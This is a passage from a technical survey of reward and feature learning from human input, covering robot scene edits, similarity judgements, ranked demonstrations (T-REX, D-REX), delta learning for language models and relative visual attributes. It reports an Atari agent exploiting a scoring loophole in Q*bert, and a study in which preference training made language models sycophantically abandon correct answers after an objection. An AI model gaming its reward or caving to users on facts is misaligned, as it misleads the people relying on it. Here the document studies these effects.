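With FERRET, a method Ngui and colleagues presented in October 2026, a person can teach the robot a feature that isn't on the list. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Suppose the arm passes over a laptop with a cup beside it. The person slides the laptop away and leaves the cup where it is. The arm's path, its posture and its distance from the cup are the same before and after, so none of them can explain why the second scene is better.

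The person edits a virtual scene through a headset. The series of scenes forms a feature trace, which the network learns from much as it would from a trace made with the arm. The person can also change an object's properties, for instance by replacing an empty cup with a full one. Some preferences are impossible to teach by moving the arm. If the cup and the laptop are both on the table and the person wants them farther apart, moving the arm doesn't change the distance between them.

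FERL gives its network one long list of numbers for the robot and the objects. Ngui and colleagues tried two other designs. Their relational model describes each object $o$ separately, in terms of its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as "open", "fragile" or "hot". The description $r_o$ also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. The same small network $g$ scores every object, and the model combines the scores into one feature:

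$$\phi = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_o e^{g(r_o)/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

The softplus function keeps the result positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1. The part inside the brackets is close to the highest score. For example, scores of 3 and 0 combine to 3.00, and two scores of 3 combine to 3.35. A laptop directly under the hand therefore produces a high value whatever else is on the table. Because the model uses relative positions, sliding the laptop 10 cm to the left has the same effect on the laptop's score as moving the hand 10 cm to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace.

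The graph model represents the scene as a set of linked points, with one for the hand, one for each object's centre and eight for its corners. Information passes along the links to the hand, where the model calculates the feature. Because the objects are linked to each other, this model can in principle represent "an open cup next to a laptop", which the relational model cannot. The researchers tested two versions. One, called SoftGraph, limits the influence of large or distant objects, such as the table, and passes information along the links once instead of twice.

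They compared these three networks with FERL's in three situations. When the laptop was the only object to consider, all four could learn the feature from arm traces, but only the relational model learned much the same feature from scene edits. With scene edits, the two graph versions spread high values over too wide an area, and FERL's network found only small patches directly above the laptop.

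In the second situation, a cup stood beside the laptop, and every network had failed with arm traces. With scene edits that moved the laptop and left the cup in place, only the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph versions again learned features that covered too wide an area, and FERL's network did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

In the third situation, the laptop mattered only when the robot was carrying an open cup. The researchers went back to arm traces but used two contrasting kinds. Half were ordinary traces with an open cup, and half were "no preference" traces with a closed cup, which train the network to give every state along the trace the same value. FERL's network receives no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned one feature for both cases. The graph versions did best here, with almost no error for the closed cup,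 but the relational model had done better with scene edits.

The researchers made all the traces themselves, and they knew which object to move and which to leave alone. They left a user study for later. Someone at home might put away the laptop and the cup together, which would make the edit as ambiguous as the arm trace.

Some evidence from ordinary users supports a related method in which the robot chooses the scene. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts with many guesses at the feature weights and plans the best path for each. It then searches for an arrangement of objects in which a choice between two of these paths would be especially informative. If the laptop and the fruit bowl are always side by side, for example, a path that avoids one avoids both, so separating them can make the choice more informative.

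Twenty-five people answered six such questions per task. In a tabletop task, the researchers asked them to favour paths that avoided electronics. The median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 when the program chose its questions carefully, 0.75 when it used random motions in randomly arranged scenes, and 0.51 when the scene stayed the same. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, so varying the scene at all may matter more here than choosing it carefully. Participants also found the carefully chosen questions easier to answer. However, the robot already had all the features and learned only their weights.

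### Asking which movements are alike

To edit a scene, people need to know which object bothers them. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead showed people three robot movements in *SIRL* and asked which two were most alike. For example, two paths might cross the table by different routes but both stay low and far from the laptop, while a third follows almost the same route as the first but passes over the laptop. Someone who pairs the first two is treating the route as less important than distance from the laptop.

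The method trains a network to turn each path into a short list of numbers, so that similar paths get similar lists. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two lists. If the person judges $A$ and $P$ to be alike and $N$ to be the odd one out, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. With a margin of 1 and $d(A,P) = 2$, the loss is 0.5 if the odd path is at a distance of 2.5, and it reaches zero at 3. The method calculates the loss a second time with $A$ and $P$ swapped, because the person hasn't singled out either of them.

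The network learns all its numbers together, and none of them has to correspond to a named feature. The answers also don't show which movements are better, so the person chooses between pairs of paths, and a second network uses those choices and the first network's numbers to learn a reward with the Bradley-Terry model. Different rewards can share the same first network. One person may want a favourite mug carried low in case it slips, while another wants the robot to stay high because steam from a meal obscures its view.

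Bobu and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world and on a simulated arm, where each path consisted of 2,037 numbers. Four features mattered to the simulated people in each. The researchers compared SIRL with four alternatives:

- a network that learned to compress and reconstruct paths without any human input
- a network trained on one simulated person's preferences
- networks trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people
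- an untrained network with random connections.

The networks that learned from people all received the same number of answers. In the grid world, SIRL did best at recovering the four features and at learning new preferences, and 100 answers were nearly as useful as 1,000. On the robot arm, SIRL had no advantage with 100 answers, but it overtook the alternatives with more and was clearly ahead at 1,000.

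The untrained network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks had learned spurious features from the rewards they were trained on, which made new rewards harder to learn. This is a good argument for teaching features separately from the reward, but it doesn't show that similarity questions are the best way to teach them.

In the user study, ten people, most of them with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm. Only two features mattered, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the researchers had described both beforehand. A network trained on the pooled answers was twice as good as the untrained one at predicting the true features. It also helped predict the participants' preferences, even for people whose similarity answers it hadn't been trained on. The effect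 was much smaller than in simulation, though, and the study didn't compare SIRL with feature traces or demonstrations.

Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle. Others struggled when one pair of paths matched in height and another pair matched in distance from the laptop. Their answer then depends on which feature they care about more, although the questions are supposed to be independent of preferences. The network also seemed to have partly mixed the two features.

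*SIRL*'s questions are extra work for people who just want the robot to behave differently. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) obtained similar data without asking for it. They let 25 people customise a small household robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The behaviours that someone tried out formed one group, and the ones they ignored formed another. The researchers then drew two behaviours from one group and one from the other, and trained a network with the same kind of loss as *SIRL*. Trying out a behaviour took nine seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds for choosing a favourite from three.

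Features learned partly from this browsing data best predicted how 42 new people ranked videos and sounds, but for head movements, an untrained network tied for first. Browsing is a rough guide to similarity because people often try things out of curiosity. The study didn't compare browsing data with answers to explicit similarity questions, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using browsing data for convenience.

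### Telling a missing feature from a misplaced one

If a robot learned to avoid a laptop that was always in the same place, the learned feature may still track the old position after someone moves the laptop. When the person then pushes the arm away from the new position, none of the robot's features explains the push, so FERL prompts the person for traces of a new feature. After enough repetitions, the robot has many near-duplicate features, which can themselves lead to spurious correlations.

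In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) added a check before the request for traces. The robot takes its planned path and the path after the push, and shifts both by the distance between the laptop's new and old positions. It then tests, one feature at a time, whether the push would have made sense if the laptop had never moved. The test is the same confidence calculation that FERL uses to detect a missing feature.

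One demonstration used a simulated arm with a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both learned features were zero before and after the push. On the shifted paths, the push lowered the total for the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The most efficient push for the laptop feature matched the actual one, so the robot had high confidence that this feature explained the push. It had low confidence in the vase feature, for which the most efficient push was no push. The robot therefore moved the laptop feature to the laptop's new position. If neither feature had explained the push, it would have asked the person to teach a new one.

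This demonstrates the idea but doesn't measure how often the diagnosis is right. The method assumes that each push is about one feature, and someone has to tune the threshold between high and low confidence. The robot also needs information about which object moved; otherwise it has to try each possibility in turn. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to recognise a feature that the robot learned badly, or a person whose pushes don't fit the standard model of human behaviour.

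*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) describes a way to use a demonstration to diagnose a robot's failure. After the robot fails, the person demonstrates the task once in the same scene. The program then searches for the smallest change to the scene's visual properties that makes the robot act much as the person did. If changing only the colour of a mug is enough, the robot had probably learned to rely on colour.

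### What each method asks of the person

| Method | What the person has to do | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scene edits | Pick out the object that matters and move it without disturbing the others | Whether the object was too close to the robot or to something else on the table |
| Similarity judgements | Compare three movements, possibly hundreds of times | Which features the network has learned, and how far the answers reflect personal priorities |
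| Diagnosis from a correction | Push the arm when it goes wrong | Which of several objects matters, if they always move together |

Diagnosis takes the least effort because the person would probably have pushed the robot's arm anyway. But the robot has to make a mistake first, perhaps by carrying coffee over the laptop, and the scene has to change during ordinary use instead of being edited by the teacher. If the cup and laptop stood together during the original lesson, the learned feature may cover both. Once the laptop has moved, a push near its new position shows that the laptop matters. But the method still moves the whole feature, including any high values that came from the cup.

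Scene edits let the teacher separate the two objects before anything goes wrong. The method is less useful when the problem is the motion itself, such as its speed or the arm's posture. Ngui and colleagues recommend correcting the arm in those cases. Similarity judgements could cover both objects and motions, and they suit properties that people recognise but cannot name. Their main drawback is that they require many answers. The user study collected 1,000 for just two features.

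## Can ranked examples teach behaviour better than any of the examples?

Feature traces and similarity judgements teach the components of a reward. A person can also rank whole attempts at a task from worst to best and leave the learner to work out what the better ones have more of. This helps when nobody can demonstrate the task well, perhaps because a robot's arm is awkward to guide or a game is too fast.

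A learner that imitates is unlikely to do better than its examples, because it copies the demonstrator's mistakes and at best averages out the random ones. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has the same limit, because it looks for a reward under which the demonstrator was already close to perfect. With a ranking, the learner only needs to find a reward that scores better attempts above worse ones, and that reward may score behaviour nobody has shown even higher.

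### Three poor paths

Suppose a robot carries coffee past a laptop three times, at distances of 5, 10 and 15 cm. The owner ranks the 15 cm path best and the 5 cm path worst, but would like the cup to stay even farther away. A robot that imitates all three paths will pass at about 10 cm, and one that imitates only the best will pass at 15 cm.

Now let the reward be $R = wd$, where $d$ is the distance in centimetres. The Bradley-Terry model gives each of the owner's choices a probability above 50% if $w$ is positive and below 50% if it is negative, so training makes $w$ positive. Its size doesn't affect which path is best. If the table has room for a path 40 cm from the laptop, that path gets the highest reward, although the robot has never seen one more than 15 cm away.

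The owner might think 25 cm is enough and prefer to have the coffee sooner. The ranking doesn't show where more distance stops being better, so the robot keeps as much distance as it can.

A spurious feature causes more trouble. Suppose the arm also rose as it moved outwards, so that the cup travelled 10, 20 and 30 cm above the table. With height $h$ as a second feature, the reward is $R = w_1 d + w_2 h$. Because $h$ is twice $d$ on all three paths, weights of 0.2 and 0 fit the ranking as well as weights of 0 and 0.1. The first pair sends the cup 40 cm away from the laptop. The second makes the robot lift the cup as high as it can, say to 80 cm, and ignore the laptop. A path straight over the keyboard at that height then scores 8, while the best of the three examples scores 3.

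Imitating the best example would at least have kept the coffee 15 cm from the laptop. An imitator copies an irrelevant property at the level shown in the example, but a robot that optimises a learned reward pushes that property to its limit. Adding a last-ranked example with the coffee high up but close to the laptop would rule out the second pair of weights.

### Learning from badly played games

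Brown, Goo and colleagues turned this idea into a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). A neural network gives each state a reward. Training minimises the same ordering loss that FERL uses for feature traces, but compares the total rewards of two recorded runs instead of a feature's values in two states. An agent then practises on its own to learn behaviour that earns a high reward from the network, a process called reinforcement learning.

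The researchers used only 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games. Twelve demonstrations make 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to learn from screen images. They therefore cut segments of 50 to 100 images from the demonstrations, paired them, and labelled the segment from the better demonstration as better. This produced about 6,000 training pairs for most games. Many of the labels must be wrong, since good players sometimes play badly, but the errors partly cancel out.

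They also never let the segment from the better game start earlier than the segment from the worse one. This improved the results, perhaps because it stopped the program from comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one. It also biases the network towards giving higher rewards to later stages of a game, which suits games where a player makes steady progress.

The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and the researchers ranked them by their real scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. After 50 million frames of practice, the agents reached these average scores:

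| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have done somewhat worse. T-REX also beat two imitation methods in seven games, but this is a weaker test, because one of those methods scored below the average demonstration in every game.

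The reward network's scores followed the real ones closely in five games, even for play much better than any demonstration. In Pong, the network had learned to favour long games that neither side clearly won or lost. A weak player who improves probably takes longer to lose, so length would have correlated with the ranking, as height did in the coffee example. In Q*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, and the agent got its huge score because it happened to find a repeatable scoring trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

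T-REX did better than the demonstrations with two of three simulated walking robots, where the goal was to move forward as fast as possible. With the third, a four-legged robot called Ant, it did worse than the best demonstration in one of the two tests.

Trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX clearly beat the best human demonstration in three of five Atari games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. The rankings again came from the real scores. When online workers instead ranked the original demonstrations by watching videos, they put between 63% and 88% of the pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

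### Making a ranking out of noise

Sometimes the demonstrations are of similar quality and come with no ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, dealt with this by making bad examples on purpose. Their method, D-REX, trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, then has it repeat the task with a share of its actions chosen at random. For Atari games, they recorded 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions. They ranked runs with less noise above runs with more and gave the ranking to T-REX.

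Ranking an imitating agent's behaviour by how much noise was added assumes that the agent is clearly better than random and that more noise makes it worse. Both were true on average in the tasks tested. A property that becomes less common as noise increases then looks desirable, one that becomes more common looks undesirable, and one that stays the same looks irrelevant.

However, noise disrupts bad habits as well as skills. If a demonstrator always carried the cup over the laptop, the noisier runs would do so less often, and the learned reward would favour going over the laptop. D-REX can therefore improve on what a demonstrator already does better than chance, but it cannot identify a consistent mistake, which a person ranking the runs could do.

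Brown and colleagues also worked out when a learner is certain to do better than its demonstrator. Let $J$ be the total reward a behaviour earns under the true reward function, with each later step counting for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The learner will beat the average demonstration if

$$J(\text{best possible}) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

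The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the features of the learner's behaviour differ from those of the best behaviour, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward error of 0.01 adds 2 to the required shortfall, out of a possible total reward of 100 if each state earns at most 1.

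So a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, and small errors in the reward matter a lot in long tasks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may succeed without meeting it. It is hard to use because checking it requires knowing the true reward.

A second result explains why rankings help reduce those errors. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights, and a random one rules out half of them on average. About seven random comparisons would therefore remove 99% of the possibilities by volume. With many features, the remaining weights can still differ a great deal, because in 100 dimensions a ball with 1% of another ball's volume has 95% of its radius. The estimate also assumes random comparisons, whereas D-REX's all come from adding noise to the same agent.

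D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14 for the best demonstration. It used one demonstration for each of two walking robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. Its Atari scores were on average 39% higher than those of the best demonstrations, excluding Q*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole. On the hopping robot, D-REX nearly doubled the demonstrator's result, but GAIL, an imitation method, did better (2,700 against 2,072 for D-REX).

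The researchers also checked whether D-REX had learned only that surviving longer is good. They trained other agents with a fixed reward for every time step, and D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

### From games to a surgical tool

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) tried T-REX on a robot that cuts tissue with a heated instrument. The tissue is attached to a surface at one point, and the robot has to move the instrument there. It cannot see the point directly, so it has to infer the location from how the tissue stretches, as recorded by a depth camera.

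The researchers made 1,800 poor demonstrations in a simulator by moving the arm between random positions and sometimes to the correct one. They ranked these with a formula that gives a higher reward the closer the instrument is to the attachment point. After training on the ranked demonstrations, the simulated robot succeeded about 80% of the time. An agent trained directly on the formula succeeded almost 90% of the time, while one that imitated an equal number of expert demonstrations did much worse than either.

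They then used the system on a real robot arm and beef muscle without further training. The learned policy proposed 200 paths for each attempt, and the robot followed the one with the highest learned reward, then made a pre-programmed cutting motion. The robot succeeded in five of seven attempts. In the other two, it stopped just short of the attachment point, apparently because the real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue.

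This is evidence that a reward learned from ranked failures can guide a physical robot, but the conditions were favourable. The true ranking depended only on distance, and the wandering paths varied at random in most other ways, so the network had little to confuse with distance. No surgeon or other person did any ranking, and Karimi and colleagues left a test with human rankings for later.

The task was also short. *SPLASH!* (2025), which builds on D-REX, says that methods of this type struggle with long tasks, likely because cutting them into segments can mean comparing parts that have little to do with each other.

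### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

A language model that imitates answers worse than its own usually gets worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the same answers can improve the model if each is paired with an even worse one. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without first training a separate reward model.

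In the first experiment, an answer counted as better if it had more bold headings. A small model from Meta's Llama family initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average was almost unchanged at 6.1.

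No answer in the pairs had more than three headings, so the model extrapolated. It also used far more headings than a reader would want, just as the robot with the coffee kept going to the far edge of the table.

The second experiment concerned overall quality. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model. Its average score on eight standard tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the preferred answers were no better than what the model could already write.

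Geng and colleagues ran a large-scale test with Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training a language model to follow instructions. In the original recipe, models with up to 72 billion parameters write the answers, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, judges them at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the questions and the half-trained Tülu model, which scored 57.2 on average over 11 tests. They replaced the answers with ones from two small models and always labelled the larger one's answer as better.

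| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Average score of the preferred model | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original recipe, judged by GPT-4o | Original recipe | – | 63.0 |

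The best dataset built from small models' responses did as well as the original. The small models were weak on average, but not at every skill. On a set of competition mathematics problems, training raised Tülu's score from 31.2 to 42.6, still well below the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's 63.1, so that gain doesn't show that Tülu surpassed its teacher. Following precise instructions is a better example, because Tülu started at 71.3, already above Qwen's 64.0, and reached 78.6. The result for the pair in the first row is also hard to explain by imitation, because the preferred model scored more than 11 points below Tülu overall.

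### Differences that teach nothing

To find out which differences matter, the researchers made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. Tülu generally improved more as the gap between the two models' average ratings widened, until the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less once they were about as good as Tülu's own. With imitation, the results kept improving as the teacher got stronger, but only teachers stronger than Tülu helped. Tülu had already imitated answers from strong models, which may have left less to gain from more imitation.

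Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model and the rejected ones from another large Qwen model. During training, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than what the model would write, because training then discourages good answers. They leave open what makes a difference between answers useful, apart from its size.

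They also proved that learning from two weak teachers can work in a much simpler setting. Each model there is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it answers yes or no depending on which side of a dividing plane a case lies. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the perfect one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Preferring the better teacher's answers moves the student, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This helps at first if

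$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, o > 0,$$

where $o$ measures how far the errors in that difference point the same way as the student's own errors.

If a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The first term is then about 0.10, so the student improves as long as $o$ is below 0.12. Randomly chosen errors have almost nothing in common in a space with many dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

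The improvement can be tiny, though. If the errors are completely unrelated, the student in this example can reach at most about 80.2%. Training must also stop at the right moment, because if it continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along the difference between the teachers and is right only 57% of the time. Real language models also learn from much of the same text and probably share many errors, which the assumption of random errors leaves out.

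### What later tests found

Several later experiments support the basic claim. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer open model that got worse with further imitation of reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same reasoning became useful again when it was paired with much worse answers.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern in a model trained to reason step by step. Pairs from two weak models helped it about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose answers a program had checked for correctness. Widening the gap between the weak models hardly affected results in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved results in science and programming. The point where gains level off may therefore depend on what the test measures.

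Lee and colleagues also trained the model on pairs in which the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right, and it still improved slightly in mathematics. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% for all four combinations of right and wrong answers. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model learns from the order of each pair. They conclude that much of the useful difference is in the quality of the reasoning, but since the order hardly mattered, some of the gain may come from the training itself.

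*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trained a separate set of changes to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the difference within each of three weak model pairs, then merged the changes. The average score on four reasoning tests rose from 72.5 to 79.3, compared with 77.2 for the best single pair and 74.9 for mixing all the pairs in one training run. A pair from another model family, trained to search for information, lowered the score on a search test by 1.3 points, even though the larger model in the pair was supposed to be better.

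*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. It compared data from single pairs of models with data from many models ranked by a language model judge. An OLMo model with 1 billion parameters gained an average of 4.8 points from the judged data but lost 0.14 with the single pairs. Six other models also did better with the judged data.

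They attribute the gap to spurious features. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who picks the preferred answer by its bullet points alone, guessing when both or neither have them, will be right 80% of the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.9 - 0.3| = 0.8.$$

More answers from the same two models don't change this. In the real data, the larger Qwen model wrote the longer answer about 82% of the time. With one pair of models, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the preferred answers to mathematics problems from the rejected ones by their formatting. During training, the students became very good at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers without improving on the tests. When Curci and colleagues drew the answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four students improved more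 than with single pairs, but far less than with the judged data.

These results are hard to reconcile with the successful Tülu experiment, which also used a single pair. The two studies used different students, questions and answering models, and neither isolates which difference was responsible. Curci and colleagues did not directly remove the formatting differences, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

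A ranking can also teach a property that can't be seen in any single example. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave up correct answers to factual questions after an objection. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in about 12% of the time before training on ranked pairs and 32% afterwards. Training only on the pairs from one large and one small Qwen model raised the rate to 35%. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the small one.

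Almost none of the training examples contained a user correcting a fact, and the researchers found none in which the preferred answer wrongly gave in. Yet when they reversed the labels on the same pairs, the student's rate of wrongly giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted much of the variation in the student's rate. Imitating the preferred answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full ranked dataset did. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs made little difference, which suggests that the tendency was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

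## How are visual concepts taught by comparing images?

A teacher in computer vision usually compares images by a single named property, for instance by saying which of two shoes is sportier, rather than ranking whole attempts or answers.

Yes-or-no labels are enough for some visual properties, such as whether an animal has spots, but others have no natural dividing line. People may disagree about whether a leather trainer is "sporty", yet all agree that it is sportier than a court shoe and less sporty than a running shoe. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, made the same point with photographs of celebrities. They expected people to give inconsistent answers about whether Hugh Laurie is smiling in one picture, but to agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson and more than Jared Leto. They expected numerical ratings to be inconsistent too. They argued this from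 examples and did not measure how much people disagree.

### Relative attributes

Parikh and Grauman's method learns a separate scoring function for each property. The teacher supplies ordered pairs, in which one image shows more of the property, and tied pairs, in which both show about the same amount. If a list of numbers $x$ describes an image, its score is $w \cdot x$, and the learner has to find the weights $w$. Finding the weights that satisfy as many pairs as possible would take too much computation, so the program minimises

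$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\Big(\sum \xi_{ij}^2 + \sum \gamma_{ij}^2\Big),$$

where $w \cdot (x_i - x_j) \geq 1 - \xi_{ij}$ for every ordered pair, with $\xi_{ij} \geq 0$, and $|w \cdot (x_i - x_j)| \leq \gamma_{ij}$ for every tied pair.

An ordered pair adds no penalty if the first image scores at least one point higher than the second, a cut-off that the Bradley-Terry model lacks. If the first image scores only 0.4 higher, the shortfall $\xi$ is 0.6 and the penalty is its square, 0.36. If it scores 0.5 lower, the shortfall is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. A tied pair whose scores differ by 0.4 adds 0.16. The constant $C$ sets how much these errors count relative to the first term, which keeps the weights small. With small weights, two images can score a full point apart only if they differ clearly in the direction of $w$, and this gap is called the margin.

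Using an ordinary yes-or-no classifier's confidence as the score would be simpler, but the classifier learns only to separate smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Nothing in its training makes it put a grin farther from the dividing line than a faint smile. Parikh and Grauman compared the two approaches on 2,688 outdoor scenes from eight categories and 800 photographs of eight celebrities. The ranking functions ordered 89% of new scene pairs and 82% of new face pairs correctly, compared with 80% and 67% for the classifiers' confidence.

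One colleague, who didn't know the details of the work, provided all the labels by ranking categories instead of single images. For example, the colleague ranked Miley Cyrus above Jared Leto for smiling, so every photograph of her was labeled as smiling more than every photograph of him. This saves the teacher a lot of work but must make some labels wrong.

The scores also let a teacher describe a category for which the program has no pictures. Suppose giraffes have an average furriness score of 1 and rabbits 5. If the teacher says that bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits, the program sets the bears' average halfway, at 3. If the teacher says only that bears are furrier than giraffes, the program adds the typical gap between neighbouring categories to the giraffes' score. If the teacher doesn't mention furriness, the program uses the average score of all the training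 images. It represents each category as a probability distribution over scores on several properties, and assigns a new picture to the category that makes the picture's scores most probable.

The halfway point is a guess, since an ordering doesn't show how far apart items are. Even so, with six known categories and two unseen ones, this method recognised images better than a program that had a yes-or-no list of properties for each category. It also beat a stronger method that placed categories in the same way but used classifier confidence as the scores. When only three of the eight categories were known, it no longer did better than the stronger method. Two comparisons per property between known categories were generally enough, but with only one, it did worse than the stronger method on faces. Accuracy changed little when the teacher compared the new category with more distant ones, which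 is useful because a teacher may not know every category the program has learned.

In a test with 18 people, the program described an image by three properties, and each person tried to pick it out of three images. With descriptions such as "more open than this scene, less open than that one", they chose correctly 48% of the time. With yes-or-no descriptions, they were right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing.

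### Learning what to look at

The 2011 program used standard, hand-designed numerical summaries of each image's layout and colours as input, rather than the pixels themselves. In *Deep Relative Attributes*, Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015) instead started with a neural network that had learned to classify photographs, and trained the whole network to rank images by one property. They replaced the margin with the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model. For tied pairs, they used essentially the same loss that FERL uses for the starts and ends of traces.

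To find out how much the retraining mattered, they also ran the 2011 ranking method on the original network's features, without retraining. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ordered correctly.

| Images | 2011 method | 2011 ranking method with ready-made network features | Network retrained for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 88.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| Eight celebrities | 80.6 | 84.3 | 94.5 |
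| Shoes, easy pairs | 89.6 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| Shoes, hard pairs | 61.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Faces of many people | 63.4 | 68.0 | 82.2 |

Retraining helped on every dataset, but the result for the eight celebrities may overstate how well the network learned the visual concepts. The same people appear in the training and test photographs, and each has a fixed place in every ranking. A network that recognised Miley Cyrus could therefore rank her above Jared Leto for smiling without looking at her mouth. In the last dataset, people had compared individual photographs, so recognising a face would help much less. A rival method that searched for the relevant part of the face did better on that dataset, at 84.7%. Souri and colleagues suggest that their network was limited by noisy labels and the small size of features such as teeth and eyes.

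Results were weakest on the hard shoe pairs, which people also found difficult to tell apart. The training data contained mostly easier comparisons.

### Generating pairs that are hard to order

Photographs from the web include few pairs of shoes that differ only slightly in a quality such as how supportive they look. In *Thinking Outside the Pool*, Yu and Grauman (2019) had a program create such pairs and asked people to label them.

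The system has three networks. One ranks images by a property. Another, trained in advance, generates an image from a list of settings for its attributes and for things like pose and lighting. The third chooses the settings for two images at a time, and learns to choose pairs that raise the ranking network's error. The resulting pairs go to five workers on Mechanical Turk, who vote on which image has more of the property. Workers could also reject a pair as illegible, and they rejected 17%.

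Yu and Grauman gave every method the same number of human labels, covering about 4,000 pairs for each of ten shoe properties and about 500 for each of eight face properties. Their own method replaced half of the real pairs with generated ones. Average accuracy was 87.6% for shoes, up from 86.7% with real pairs alone, and 85.0% for faces, up from 82.3%. The mixed training set did better on twelve of the eighteen properties, equally well on two and worse on four. The largest loss was for "mouth open", which fell from 87.5% to 79.2%. Yu and Grauman attribute this to an image generator that drew mouths poorly.

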